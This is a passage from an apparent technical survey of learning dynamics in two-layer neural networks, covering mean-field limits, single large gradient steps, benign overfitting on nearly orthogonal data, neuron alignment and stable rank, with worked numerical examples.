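Their own proof avoids the exponential by tracking how a small error grows as a neuron aligns. The neuron's overlap α with the target grows at a rate of about α^(k−1), so an error δ in α satisfies dδ/dt ≈ (k−1)α^(k−2)δ, which makes δ proportional to α^(k−1). As α rises from 1/√d to 1, the error grows by a factor of d^((k−1)/2), which is about 32,000 for k = 4 and d = 1,000.

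Neurons can still pass errors to one another. They align at different times, so an error that one neuron has amplified could push another, which would amplify it again when it aligned. Near-orthogonality does help prevent this. How strongly one neuron's error pushes another depends on their overlap, and neurons that have not yet aligned point in almost perpendicular directions. On average, too little error passes between them to start a chain reaction.

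For exponents of 4 and above, the resulting theorem holds until the network has learned the target, but it requires d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) examples. Simulations suggest far fewer are enough. In 32 dimensions, Glasgow and colleagues compared networks of different widths with a much wider one and found that the squared difference in output fell at least as fast as 1/m, starting from 4,096 neurons. They looked for a target on which this would fail and did not find one.

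The newest result removes the time limit under a different condition. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, assume that the infinite network's excess loss falls at least as fast as t^(−c), and that the square root of this loss, added up over all of training, is at most of order log d. The squared difference between the two networks' outputs then stays below a power of d times m^(−min(1, c/6)) at all times. For c = 3, using a hundred times as many neurons reduces this bound by a factor of ten. "Weak" means that the result compares the networks' outputs, not their individual neurons.

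The condition on the accumulated loss rules out long plateaus. If the loss stays near its starting value for a time of order d, as it does for a target of exponent 4, the total is of order d and far exceeds log d. The available guarantees therefore cover different cases:

| Result | Time covered | Width required | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | log d | A power of d | Certain degree-4 polynomials |
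| Glasgow and colleagues, single direction | d^(k/2−1) | d^(13k) | Neurons of fixed length |
| Zhou and colleagues | r/log m | d³ | Perpendicular targets, few of them |
| Glasgow and Bruna | Unlimited | A power of d | No long plateaus |

Zhou and colleagues compare their network with a finite, symmetrised one rather than an infinite one. In the symmetrised network, each neuron appears with every combination of coordinate signs and every ordering of the irrelevant coordinates. This cancels the same terms as infinite width would, and it keeps each real neuron matched to a copy with the same starting point.

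They need this because an infinite network can behave in ways that no practical one does. It contains neurons with arbitrarily good starting overlaps, which can dominate if lengths are free to grow. For a single target of exponent 4, Glasgow and colleagues estimate that the infinite network learns in a time of order √d, while a network of realistic width takes time of order d. The neurons responsible start with overlaps above d^(−1/4). In 1,000 dimensions this threshold is 0.18, and about one random neuron in 70 million exceeds it.

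### What more width changes

Extra width makes training more predictable, since the output depends less on the random initialisation. It also improves the best starting overlaps, but only slowly. In the network of Zhou and colleagues, the time needed to find the single directions is proportional to 1/log m, where m is the number of neurons, so halving that time requires squaring the number of neurons. With a small initialisation, around P log P neurons were already enough to give each of P targets a well-placed neuron.

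With the factor 1/m, the total force from these interactions stays the same as the network gets wider, because doubling the number of neurons halves each push and doubles the number of pushes. Other ways of scaling the output can make a wide network lazy instead.

Nor does width bring the neurons closer to right angles, since their typical overlap at the start depends on the input dimension alone.

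Glasgow and colleagues' main bound on the distance from the infinitely wide network falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons m or the number of examples n, whichever is smaller. Once m exceeds n, adding neurons without adding examples does not improve the bound.

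## One very large gradient step

Most of the proofs so far use gradient flow, or steps small enough to stay close to it. But the first step can also be so large that it moves each neuron by about the length of its weight vector. After one such step, the neurons are no longer nearly orthogonal.

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) and *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) began this line of work. Their networks start with random weight vectors of length about 1 and an output close to zero. Training takes one gradient step on the incoming weights and then fits the outgoing weights separately. The usual comparison is with random features, the same network without the gradient step.

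### Why the first gradient has almost rank one

Because the output starts near zero, the residual is essentially the target. The first step moves neuron i by ηaᵢgᵢ, where η is the step size and gᵢ is the average of y σ′(wᵢ · x) x over the batch, the set of examples used for the step. This formula involves no other neuron, so the neurons are decoupled during the first step regardless of the angles between them.

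Suppose the target is a sum of functions of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and let bₖₚ be the degree-k Hermite coefficient of the function along vₚ. For Gaussian inputs and a very large batch,

gᵢ ≈ c₁ Σₚ b₁ₚvₚ + 2c₂ Σₚ b₂ₚρᵢₚvₚ + 3c₃ Σₚ b₃ₚρᵢₚ²vₚ + …

where ρᵢₚ is the overlap of neuron i with vₚ. (This leaves out a small term along wᵢ itself.) The first sum contains no overlaps, so it is the same vector for every neuron. In 1,000 dimensions the overlaps are about 0.03, which makes the second sum roughly 16 times smaller if the coefficients are similar. All the neurons therefore move along nearly the same line, forward or backward depending on the sign of aᵢ. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one.

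A smaller batch adds noise, some of which is common to all the neurons and tilts the shared line. For a target with a single direction, *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) gives the overlap between the shared line and the target direction as b₁/√(b₁² + E[y²]d/n), where n is the batch size. For an erf target, the overlap is 0.69 when n = d and 0.95 when n = 10d.

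For each neuron, the rest of the noise can be as long as the shared part, but it points in nearly perpendicular directions for different neurons, so it doesn't build up along any one direction. Ba and colleagues prove that when the batch size, the dimension and the number of neurons N grow in proportion, the largest singular value of this remaining noise is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

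### From nearly perpendicular to aligned

Outgoing weights are typically about 1/√N in size here, so a typical neuron moves a distance θ/√N along the shared line, where θ is the step size times the length of the shared gradient. Two neurons that move the same way gain an overlap of about θ²/N, as long as they move much less than their own length. For 1,000 neurons:

| Strength of the step, θ | Distance a typical neuron moves | Overlap from the shared move | Functions of the shared direction that become learnable |
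|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Linear |
| N^(1/4), about 5.6 | 0.18 | 0.03 | Quadratic |
| N^(1/3), about 10 | 0.32 | 0.09 | Cubic |
| N^(1/2), about 32 | 1 | 0.5 | Any |

The largest of these steps has size √N, N or d, depending on how a paper scales the output. In each case, the step moves a typical neuron's weight vector by about the vector's own length.

The last column combines results from several papers. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, proved the thresholds between the smallest and largest steps. The thresholds follow from the power law for Hermite parts. A shared overlap of θ²/N gives each pair of neurons a degree-k interaction of (θ²/N)ᵏ. Over N neurons this adds up to N(θ²/N)ᵏ, which exceeds 1 once θ is above N^((k−1)/2k). At the quadratic threshold, the shared overlap matches the 0.03 typical of random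 vectors.

When θ is of order 1, the change is barely detectable in any one pair of neurons. But the combined change across all pairs can give the weight matrix one unusually large singular value, as in the aligned group that Demir and Doğan studied. Ba and colleagues calculate when this happens, and with as many neurons as dimensions, it requires θ above 1.

### Why near-orthogonal neurons learn only linear functions

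If the neurons stay nearly orthogonal, the degree-2 parts of two neurons have a correlation of about 0.001. When the number of examples is proportional to d, these parts behave like independent noise in the regression, and only the degree-1 parts help predict the target. Ba and colleagues prove that, for steps with θ of order 1, the trained network has the same error as a noisy linear model. After one such step, the network always beats random features if the activation and the target both have a degree-1 part, but it can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. Its advantage over random features vanishes as the network becomes much wider than the input dimension.

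For an erf target, the best linear function misses about 9% of the variance, and a giant step can remove this error. A neuron that has moved a distance κ along the target direction computes erf(κz + ξ), where z is the input's component along that direction and ξ comes from the neuron's random part. Averaging over many neurons with different random parts gives erf(κz/√3), so neurons with κ = √3 together reproduce the target exactly. Because outgoing weights vary, some neurons will have moved about this far. Ba and colleagues prove that the error then falls as d/n. They show that a giant step also outperforms the best linear function for a tanh network learning a tanh target, but their bound is too loose to establish this for every pair of activation and target.

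Moniri and colleagues found that between these extremes the error falls in steps as θ grows, one at each threshold. They tested the first nonlinear threshold with 500 neurons, 300 dimensions and 1,000 examples, comparing two targets with the same linear part and the same total variance. The rest of the target was noise in one case and a quadratic function in the other. The network's errors on the two targets were similar up to about the predicted threshold, and beyond it the error was lower on the quadratic target.

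Losing near-orthogonality does not by itself improve predictions. If the target has no degree-1 part and n is proportional to d, the shared direction consists entirely of noise. A large step still aligns the neurons along it, but Moniri and colleagues show that the error on new data stays the same, at least for θ below order √N. The improvement in other cases therefore comes from alignment with the target, and the overlap between neurons is a side effect.

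### How batch size decides the number of directions

If the target has a degree-1 part, the first step finds only one direction, the weighted sum of the vₚ in the first term of gᵢ. More data makes that direction more accurate but does not separate the individual vₚ. One step can find several directions only if the degree-2 term dominates, so Damian and colleagues subtract the estimated linear part of the labels before training. Each neuron then moves along Σₚ b₂ₚρᵢₚvₚ, which weights the target directions by that neuron's random overlaps. These directions differ between neurons and together span the target subspace.

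The degree-2 signal is weaker by a factor of about √d, so learning it takes a larger step and a larger batch. In general, the degree-k term has size d^(−(k−1)/2) and the noise has size √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the noise once the number of examples n is above dᵏ. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) proves that when k is the lowest degree in the target, dᵏ examples are necessary and sufficient for a single step. With fewer examples, only a vanishing fraction of each weight vector lies in the target subspace.

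Damian and colleagues show that a network can learn a polynomial of degree q that depends on only r directions of a d-dimensional input from about d²r + drᑫ examples, while a kernel method needs about dᑫ. For r = 10, q = 4 and d = 1,000, that is about 20 million examples instead of a trillion.

Dandi and colleagues tested the effect of the linear part using a target with two directions in 512 dimensions. With a plain giant step, the error stayed on the same plateau even when n was above d². When they first subtracted the linear part, the error at about d² examples fell below that of a quadratic kernel method.

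A single step saves time but not data. For a target with one direction and lowest degree k, Dandi and colleagues give these costs, up to constants:

| Lowest degree | One example per step | One giant step | Several steps with batches of about d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d steps, d examples | d examples | 1 step, d examples |
| 2 | d log d steps, d log d examples | d² examples | log d steps, d log d examples |
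| k above 2 | dᵏ⁻¹ steps, dᵏ⁻¹ examples | dᵏ examples | dᵏ⁻² steps, dᵏ⁻¹ examples |

The last column is a conjecture for degrees of 2 and above. For k = 4 in 1,000 dimensions, a giant step uses a trillion examples, while online SGD uses a billion. But many computers can process the trillion examples in parallel, whereas online SGD has to take its billion steps one after another.

### What later steps can add

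With several giant steps and a fresh batch of about d examples for each, the network can learn further directions, provided that the ones it already knows make them visible. Take the target z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two input coordinates. The first step moves the neurons along the first axis by some distance s. The second gradient then has a component along the second axis equal to

E[z₁z₂ σ′(w · x) z₂] ≈ E[z₁ σ′(w · x)] = s E[σ″(w · x)]

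This was negligible before the first step because s was about 1/√d. For the target z₁ + z₂z₃, the same calculation gives a component along the second axis that is proportional to the neuron's weight on the third axis. That weight is still about 1/√d, so the second step adds no new direction.

Dandi and colleagues prove the general rule, known as a staircase property. A later step can add a direction if the target has a linear part along that direction when the learned coordinates are held fixed. Their proof uses the squared loss and includes the interactions between neurons that arise after the first step.

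Perpendicular target features can fail this test. Consider the two targets

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² = √2 v + 2vu

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂² = √2 v + v² + u²

where v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The first step finds v in both cases. In the first target, u then appears linearly and the second step finds it. In the second target, which is a sum of two identical functions of perpendicular directions, no fixed number of these steps ever finds u. The two ReLU neurons that merged along the bisector of their targets faced the same obstacle, and the time they took to separate grew with log d.

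Width can partly replace a second step. A network with a fixed number of neurons needs two steps to learn z₁ + z₁z₂, but a network whose width is proportional to d needs only one. Its neurons' random parts still carry linear information about every coordinate, which the regression can multiply by functions of z₁. In 256-dimensional simulations by Dandi and colleagues, one step gave a much lower error than random features on z₁ + z₁z₂ but did no better than them on z₁ + z₂z₃.

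### Two steps on the same examples

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out how a second step depends on the sizes of both steps. Write the step sizes as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. After the first step, each neuron's input includes a multiple of ŷ, the linear prediction that the shared direction gives for an example. Expanding the second gradient in powers of ŷ produces a series of new vectors, the averages of y ŷᵏ x for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The k-th one changes the weight matrix by an amount of order N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), so it stands out only if this exponent is not negative. The number of new vectors is therefore

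α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down,

up to a limit set by the degree of the activation.

| First step | Second step | New vectors |
|---|---|---|
| N^0.1 | N^0.3 | 0 |
| N^0.3 | N^0.3 | 1 |
| N^0.3 | N^0.4 | 2 |
| N^0.4 | N^0.4 | 4 |

If the exponents add up to less than 1/2, two steps on the same batch have the same effect as one step of their combined size. The new vectors don't necessarily point toward the target. If the second step uses a fresh batch, they never align with a target direction that lacks a degree-1 part.

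Reusing the first batch removes this restriction. Each example has already contributed its own label to the shared direction, so its prediction ŷ contains that label multiplied by d/n. The average of y ŷ² x then includes a y³ term, and cubing the labels of the degree-3 target x³ − 3x produces a degree-1 part. Transforming labels in this way can lower a target's effective exponent.

In a simulation with 14,000 dimensions, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples, two steps on the same batch aligned the second-strongest direction of the weights with this target, but two steps on separate batches did not. Online SGD needs on the order of d² examples here, or about 200 million. However, Moniri and Hassani use the correlation loss for both steps, and the push it omits could matter after a large first step.

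### Small steps and the time they are given

A small step size keeps neurons nearly orthogonal only if training is also short. Ba and colleagues' linear limit holds for any fixed number of steps with θ of order 1, as the network and data grow. In their simulations, the limit matched early training but could fail after more steps. With 1,000 neurons and θ = 1, about 32 steps along an unchanged gradient would move a typical neuron by its own length.

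Over longer times, sufficiently small steps track gradient flow, and the outcome depends on the target and the initialisation, as in the earlier sections. Gradient flow can start by moving the neurons in the same shared direction as a giant step, since both respond to the degree-1 part of the target. But gradient flow recomputes the residual as the neurons move, so they can separate once the network has fitted that part. A giant step uses the initial residual throughout, so interactions between neurons cannot correct the shared direction during the step.

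| Training | Neurons afterwards | Error compared with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too small for the time allowed | Still at their random start | The same |
| A few steps with θ of order 1 | Nearly orthogonal, with a faint shared direction | Lower, but no better than the best linear function |
| Many small steps that track gradient flow | Can separate onto different features | Can be far lower, including for targets with several directions |
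| One giant step with n proportional to d | Aligned along one line | Can be far lower for functions of that one direction |

The step-size limit for deep linear networks is a case of a general rule. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) explains that a step of size η multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks only if ηλ is below 2, and it follows gradient flow closely only if ηλ is well below 1. Online SGD may need even smaller steps.

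Deep networks often train near the limit of 2, where the weights oscillate. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that larger steps near this limit improved the match between the labels and the network's tangent kernel. This kernel describes how training on one example changes the output on another. The match improved mainly while the curvature was falling, and the error on new data also improved after the oscillations. This supports the idea that large steps help feature learning, but it doesn't show that oscillation aligns neurons. The accompanying theory covers a two-layer linear network whose neurons already share one direction.

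## Training examples that are nearly orthogonal to each other

Most of the proofs so far assume plenty of data. When there are far fewer training examples than input dimensions, random examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, for the same reason that random weight vectors are. Several proofs use this to follow training on a fixed set of examples until the network fits all of them, sometimes including mislabelled ones. In these proofs, the weight vectors generally don't stay nearly perpendicular, and many end up almost parallel.

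### How close to perpendicular

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, use a condition that recurs in this research. For n training examples, the squared length of every example must exceed n times the largest dot product between two examples, up to a constant factor. If all the examples have the same length, n times the largest cosine similarity between two examples must stay below some constant.

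For Gaussian inputs the typical overlap is 1/√d, so d must be at least of order n². With n = 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.01, and n times that is 1. But the condition applies to the most similar of the 4,950 pairs, whose overlap is about 3.8/√d, so d must be at least about 144,000. The constant factor can raise this much further. For example, Frei and colleagues study the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a slope γ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. For γ = ½, their theorem requires about 83 million dimensions for 100 examples.

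### One coefficient for each example

Gradient descent changes a weight vector only by adding multiples of the training examples, so we can describe a neuron by its starting weights and one number per example. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned this description into a method of proof in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*.

In their model, each input consists of two patches, much as a photograph has an informative region and a background. One patch is yμ, where y is the label (1 or −1) and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is a noise patch ξ, which has nothing to do with the label. It is Gaussian with standard deviation τ in each coordinate and perpendicular to μ, so its length is about τ√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is

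SNR = |μ| / (τ√d)

Each neuron processes both patches with the same weights. The outgoing weights are fixed at 1/m for m neurons and −1/m for the other m. The network can fit its training examples by learning μ or by memorising the noise patches, but only learning μ helps on new data.

At any time in training, a neuron's weight vector is

w = w(0) ± α μ/|μ|² + β₁ ξ₁/|ξ₁|² + … + βₙ ξₙ/|ξₙ|²

where the sign before α is that of the outgoing weight. The coefficient α measures how far the neuron has learned the signal, and βᵢ measures how far it has memorised the noise patch of example i. Each gradient step changes them by

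change in α = (η/nm) |μ|² Σᵢ eᵢ σ′(w · yᵢμ)

change in βᵢ = ± (η/nm) |ξᵢ|² eᵢ σ′(w · ξᵢ)

Here η is the step size, and eᵢ is the steepness of the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), on example i. The value of eᵢ starts near ½ and falls toward zero as the network fits the example. The second sign is plus if the example's label matches the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight.

Near-orthogonality matters because of the term w · ξᵢ, which equals

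w(0) · ξᵢ + βᵢ + Σₖ βₖ (ξₖ · ξᵢ)/|ξₖ|², summed over the other examples k.

The sum is the interference from the other examples. For patches of similar length, it is at most n times the largest coefficient times the largest overlap, which is why the condition has a factor of n. If that product is small, βᵢ changes almost as if example i were the only one.

This bound is pessimistic. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, it allows the interference to reach 3.8 times the largest coefficient. But if the coefficients are similar and the overlaps have random signs, the terms mostly cancel and the interference is only about √(n/d) times a coefficient, which is 0.1 times in this example. This cancellation needs to be proved, because the coefficients depend on the same examples as the overlaps.

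Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, the coefficients within a neuron have little effect on one another, but the neurons still affect one another through eᵢ, which depends on the output of the whole network. As in the earlier proofs, a small initialisation delays this by keeping every eᵢ near ½ until some coefficient becomes large.

### A race between signal and noise

Cao and colleagues use the activation σ(z) = z^q for positive z and zero for negative z, with q above 2. While every eᵢ is near ½, the neuron's response to the signal grows at a rate proportional to

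|μ|² × response^(q−1)

and its response to one noise patch at a rate proportional to

(|ξ|²/n) × response^(q−1).

The factor 1/n appears because all the examples contain the signal, while only one contains a given noise patch. As with information exponents above 2, each response shoots up only after a long delay. This delay is proportional to 1/|μ|^q for the signal and to n/(τ√d)^q for the noise, so the signal comes first if

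n × SNR^q > 1.

With 100 examples and q = 3, the crossover is at an SNR of about 0.22.

The theorem confirms this up to logarithmic factors. Above the threshold, at least one neuron of each sign learns the signal, the noise coefficients stay near their starting scale, and the loss on new data is at most about six times the training loss. Below the threshold, the network reaches the same low training loss by memorising noise, and its loss on new data stays at a constant level. For q = 3, the proof requires d of order at least m⁴n⁴, which is a trillion dimensions for m = 10 and n = 100.

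Benign overfitting means that a network fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. The first case is a mild version because all the labels are correct and the network can fit them using the signal alone.

### Fitting wrong labels without harm

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the problem harder by flipping each label with a small probability p. The signal patch of a flipped example does not match its label, so the network can fit that example only by memorising its noise.

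They also used the ordinary ReLU, whose slope is either 0 or 1, so a response does not grow faster as it gets larger. The network therefore learns signal and noise together instead of one outpacing the other, and the ratio of α to the sum of the positive noise coefficients stays of order SNR² throughout training.

A rough calculation shows why the memorised noise can be harmless. By the time the network fits the data, a typical positive coefficient is of order 1, so α is about n × SNR². A new example has a new noise patch, which is nearly perpendicular to all the memorised ones. Together they produce a random response of about √(n/d). The signal is stronger if n × SNR² exceeds √(n/d), which is the same as

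n|μ|⁴ > τ⁴d.

Kou and colleagues prove this threshold, up to constants. Above it, the error on new data is at most p + exp(−n|μ|⁴/(Cτ⁴d)) for a constant C. No classifier can have an error below p, because the labels of new examples are also flipped at rate p. Below the threshold, the error is at least p + 0.1.

For 100 examples in a million dimensions, the ReLU network's crossover is at |μ| = 10τ, where the signal patch is a hundredth as long as the noise patch. With the same number of examples, the cubic activation's crossover stays near a length ratio of 0.22 in any dimension high enough for its theorem to apply. The ReLU network can use a much weaker signal because it can learn both the signal and the noise.

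Flipped examples push α in the wrong direction. If 10% of the labels are wrong and every eᵢ is equal, α grows at 80% of the speed it would have with clean labels. But the flipped examples may be harder to fit, keep larger values of eᵢ and eventually outweigh the rest. Kou and colleagues prove that the eᵢ stay within a constant factor of one another, so the correctly labelled examples still outweigh the flipped ones if p is small enough.

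In a simulation with 20 examples, 100 dimensions, 10% label noise, |μ| = 5 and τ = 1, the training loss approached zero while the error on new data reached the optimal 10%. This simulation lies outside the range of the theorem, which requires d (here 100) to be larger than n² (here 400) by a constant and logarithmic factors.

### A loss that can leave wrong labels unfitted

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example keeps changing the weights. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), is zero once the network classifies an example correctly with a margin of at least 1. In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues (2023) found that this allows a third outcome.

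Their inputs add signal and noise in the same vector. Let s be the share of an example's squared length that comes from the signal, and let there be n examples in each class, a few of them with flipped labels. Leaving out constants, the outcomes are:

| Signal share s | Labels the network fits | Predictions on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 1/n | Only the correct ones | Good |
| Between √((log n)/d) and 1/n | All | Good |
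| Too weak | All | Poor |

With 100 examples per class in a million dimensions, benign overfitting occurs for signal shares between about 0.2% and 1%. There, the signal is weak enough for the noise patches to override it on the flipped examples, but strong enough to dominate on new ones. The range shrinks as d falls and disappears at about 46,000 dimensions, so this result also needs d above order n² log n.

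### Perpendicular examples, parallel weights

The learned weight vectors are easiest to describe in a fully connected network, where each example is a single vector. Frei and colleagues trained only the incoming weights of a leaky ReLU network, so each neuron's outgoing weight stayed fixed and favoured the same class throughout training. They proved that, from any starting weights, gradient flow on nearly orthogonal examples makes the weight vectors of all neurons favouring the positive class converge to one direction, and those of all neurons favouring the negative class to another. In the limit, the weight matrix therefore has rank at most two.

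In this limit, every positive neuron responds positively to all the positive examples and negatively to all the negative ones. Up to its length, its weight vector is

(weighted sum of the positive examples) − γ × (weighted sum of the negative examples)

and a negative neuron has the same form with the classes exchanged. The weights in these sums are the same for all neurons and differ between examples by at most a constant factor. Neurons become parallel because they add up the same examples, and it makes no difference that the examples are perpendicular to one another.

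If the classes are equally large, the examples are exactly perpendicular, and the weights in the sums are equal, the overlap is 1 within a group and −2γ/(1 + γ²) between the groups. For γ = ½ this is −0.8, or an angle of about 143 degrees.

After a finite training time, the weight vectors are only approximately parallel, so these papers measure alignment by the stable rank. This is the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if all the weight vectors are parallel, and m if there are m weight vectors of equal length, all perpendicular to each other. For 1,000 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 250.

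Frei and colleagues proved that with a smoothed leaky ReLU and small enough starting weights, a single step of gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant that does not depend on the width, the dimension or the number of examples. The stable rank then stays below that constant. Like the giant steps in the previous section, the first step moves every neuron along a shared direction, which here is the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The step doesn't have to be large because the starting weights are so small.

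Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) obtained a sharper result for the ordinary leaky ReLU in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*. They showed that the stable rank of each group converges to 1. After a certain time, all neurons in a group respond with the same sign to any given example, so they receive the same updates. The differences between their weight vectors stop growing, while their lengths keep growing as log t. The gap between the stable rank and 1 therefore shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

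For the ReLU, Kou, Chen and Gu prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant. When the examples are exactly perpendicular, it converges to about 2. A ReLU neuron receives no update from an example that doesn't activate it, and with perpendicular examples, learning one example can't switch the neuron on for another. Each positive neuron therefore learns only the half of the positive examples that activated it by chance at the start. Two such neurons share about half of what they have learned, so their overlap is about 0.5 and they end up about 60 degrees apart. For m vectors of length 1 with pairwise overlaps of 0.5, the squared singular values sum to m and the largest of them is about m/2, so the stable rank is about 2.

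Whether the collapse to two directions helps on new data depends on the target. The leaky ReLU network learns a linear decision boundary, even though it has enough neurons to represent more complicated ones. If each class is a Gaussian cloud around μ or −μ, the best classifier is linear, so this restriction does little harm to accuracy. If each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin (the XOR arrangement), every linear boundary misclassifies half of the new examples.

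### Early alignment

Small starting weights again let the neurons turn before they grow. While the output is close to zero, the direction of a ReLU neuron with a positive outgoing weight moves toward

Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples that currently activate the neuron,

and that of a neuron with a negative outgoing weight moves away from this sum. The directions therefore evolve almost independently, but neurons activated by similar sets of examples turn toward similar sums.

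Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, followed the whole process for exactly perpendicular inputs of length 1 with real-valued labels. First, the neurons turn while staying tiny. One group aligns with the sum of the positively labelled examples, each multiplied by its label, and another does the same for the negative ones. A group's length grows exponentially at the rate

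√(sum of its squared labels) / n

so the group with the larger labels grows first and fits its examples while all the other neurons stay small. After a plateau near a saddle point, the second group fits the rest. In the limit of infinitely small starting weights, the final network has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the networks that fit the data exactly.

For each kind of neuron, this account requires at least one that every example in the corresponding group activates from the start. If the examples are perpendicular and the weights are random, each example activates a given neuron with probability ½, independently of the other examples. With 50 positive examples, about one neuron in 10¹⁵ responds to all of them. Boursier and colleagues note that their condition holds in the limit of infinite width, but a network of practical size would satisfy it only for a handful of examples.

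Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, avoid this problem by assuming that examples are not orthogonal. Examples with the same label have an overlap of at least μ, and examples with different labels have an overlap of at most −μ, where μ is a positive number (not the signal vector). Learning one example then helps activate a neuron on others of the same class. If at least one example of a neuron's own class activates it at the start, the neuron comes to respond to all the examples of that class and none of the other class. Some of the remaining neurons switch off permanently. These changes take time of order (log n)/√μ, after which the loss falls as 1/t and the stable rank ends up at most 2.

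Neurons can therefore align independently without near-orthogonal data, as long as their weights are small. But the proof requires them to be extremely small. Ignoring constants, its bound for 100 examples and μ = 0.1 requires a starting scale below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

The separation between turning and growing is also incomplete. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, approximates the growth of a ReLU neuron shortly before the loss drops. The product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors grows as

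exp(ct cos δ)

where δ is the angle between the neuron and its current target direction, and neurons with the same target share the constant c. By the time a neuron with cos δ = 0.9 has grown a thousandfold, one with cos δ = 0.6 has grown only a hundredfold. The leading neurons then reduce the error, so those behind rarely catch up, much as in the deflation described earlier.

Pinson uses this race to explain why one can often remove most of a trained network's weights. A few neurons started closer to a useful direction and became large, and the small ones contribute little. The derivation assumes that δ stays nearly constant while a neuron grows and that the same examples keep activating the neuron.

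### How far real data are from the condition

George and colleagues call near-orthogonality a restrictive assumption. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 numbers each. If those numbers were independent Gaussian variables, the condition d > n² would hold only for training sets of up to 55 images.

Real images are further from the condition than this suggests, because they vary mostly along fewer directions than they have pixels. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) gives a version of the condition for noise with any such structure. If the noise spreads evenly over k directions, k must be at least of order n², however many pixels the image has.

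They also object that the earlier theory predicts networks will generalise badly once the noise is strong enough, which rarely happens in practice. Experiments by Feldman and Zhang in 2020 even suggested that memorising unusual examples improves accuracy on data with many rare cases.

Xu and Chen's explanation uses a model in which each class has its own noise directions. A noise patch that the network memorised from one class therefore overlaps more with new examples of that class than with those of others, so memorised noise acts as a weak feature. It helps when a class has many training examples and its noise shares few directions with the noise of other classes. Adding examples to a large class can hurt a small one, because the noise memorised from the large class becomes more influential.

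The guarantee covers only "long-tailed" examples, which Xu and Chen define as those whose noise patches already produce a strong response in the trained neurons of the correct class. Part of the good result therefore follows from the definition.

The evidence that the mechanism also works with fewer than n² dimensions comes mostly from experiments, including the 100-dimensional simulation by Kou and colleagues. Pinson trained 250 neurons on 200 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels, which is also far fewer than n². When the starting weights were very small, many neurons became so nearly parallel that merging them reduced the network to 150 neurons and increased the loss by only 0.1%. With ordinary starting weights, merging neurons did affect the loss, although the neurons that were better aligned early in training still tended to end up larger.

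Frei and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting weights when they trained 512 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10. The stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps with standard starting weights, but it quickly dropped to 3.25 when they were 50 times smaller. Kou, Chen and Gu saw the same pattern on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The size of the starting weights therefore strongly affects whether neurons align on real images, even when the examples are far from orthogonal. However, the two CIFAR-10 networks were almost equally accurate on both training and test images.

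## Clustered data, where neurons divide the work

A leaky ReLU network trained on nearly orthogonal examples learns a linear boundary. A linear boundary fails when each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. This XOR arrangement is about the smallest classification problem in which different neurons have to handle different parts of the data.

Put the positive clusters at μ₁ = (1, −1) and −μ₁, and the negative ones at μ₂ = (1, 1) and −μ₂, so that the two directions are perpendicular. A linear rule would need a positive average over the two positive centres and a negative average over the two negative ones, but both averages equal its value at the origin. Four ReLU neurons are enough:

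f(x) = ½[σ(μ₁ · x) + σ(−μ₁ · x) − σ(μ₂ · x) − σ(−μ₂ · x)]

Each neuron covers one cluster. At μ₁ only the first neuron is active, with input 2, so f = 1. At μ₂ only the third neuron is active, and f = −1.

### Finding the clusters, then balancing them

Glasgow (2023) studies this problem in d dimensions in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of d random signs, and the label depends only on the first two. SGD trains both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of more than d examples at every step. The initial weights are small, but only by a factor that is a power of log d.

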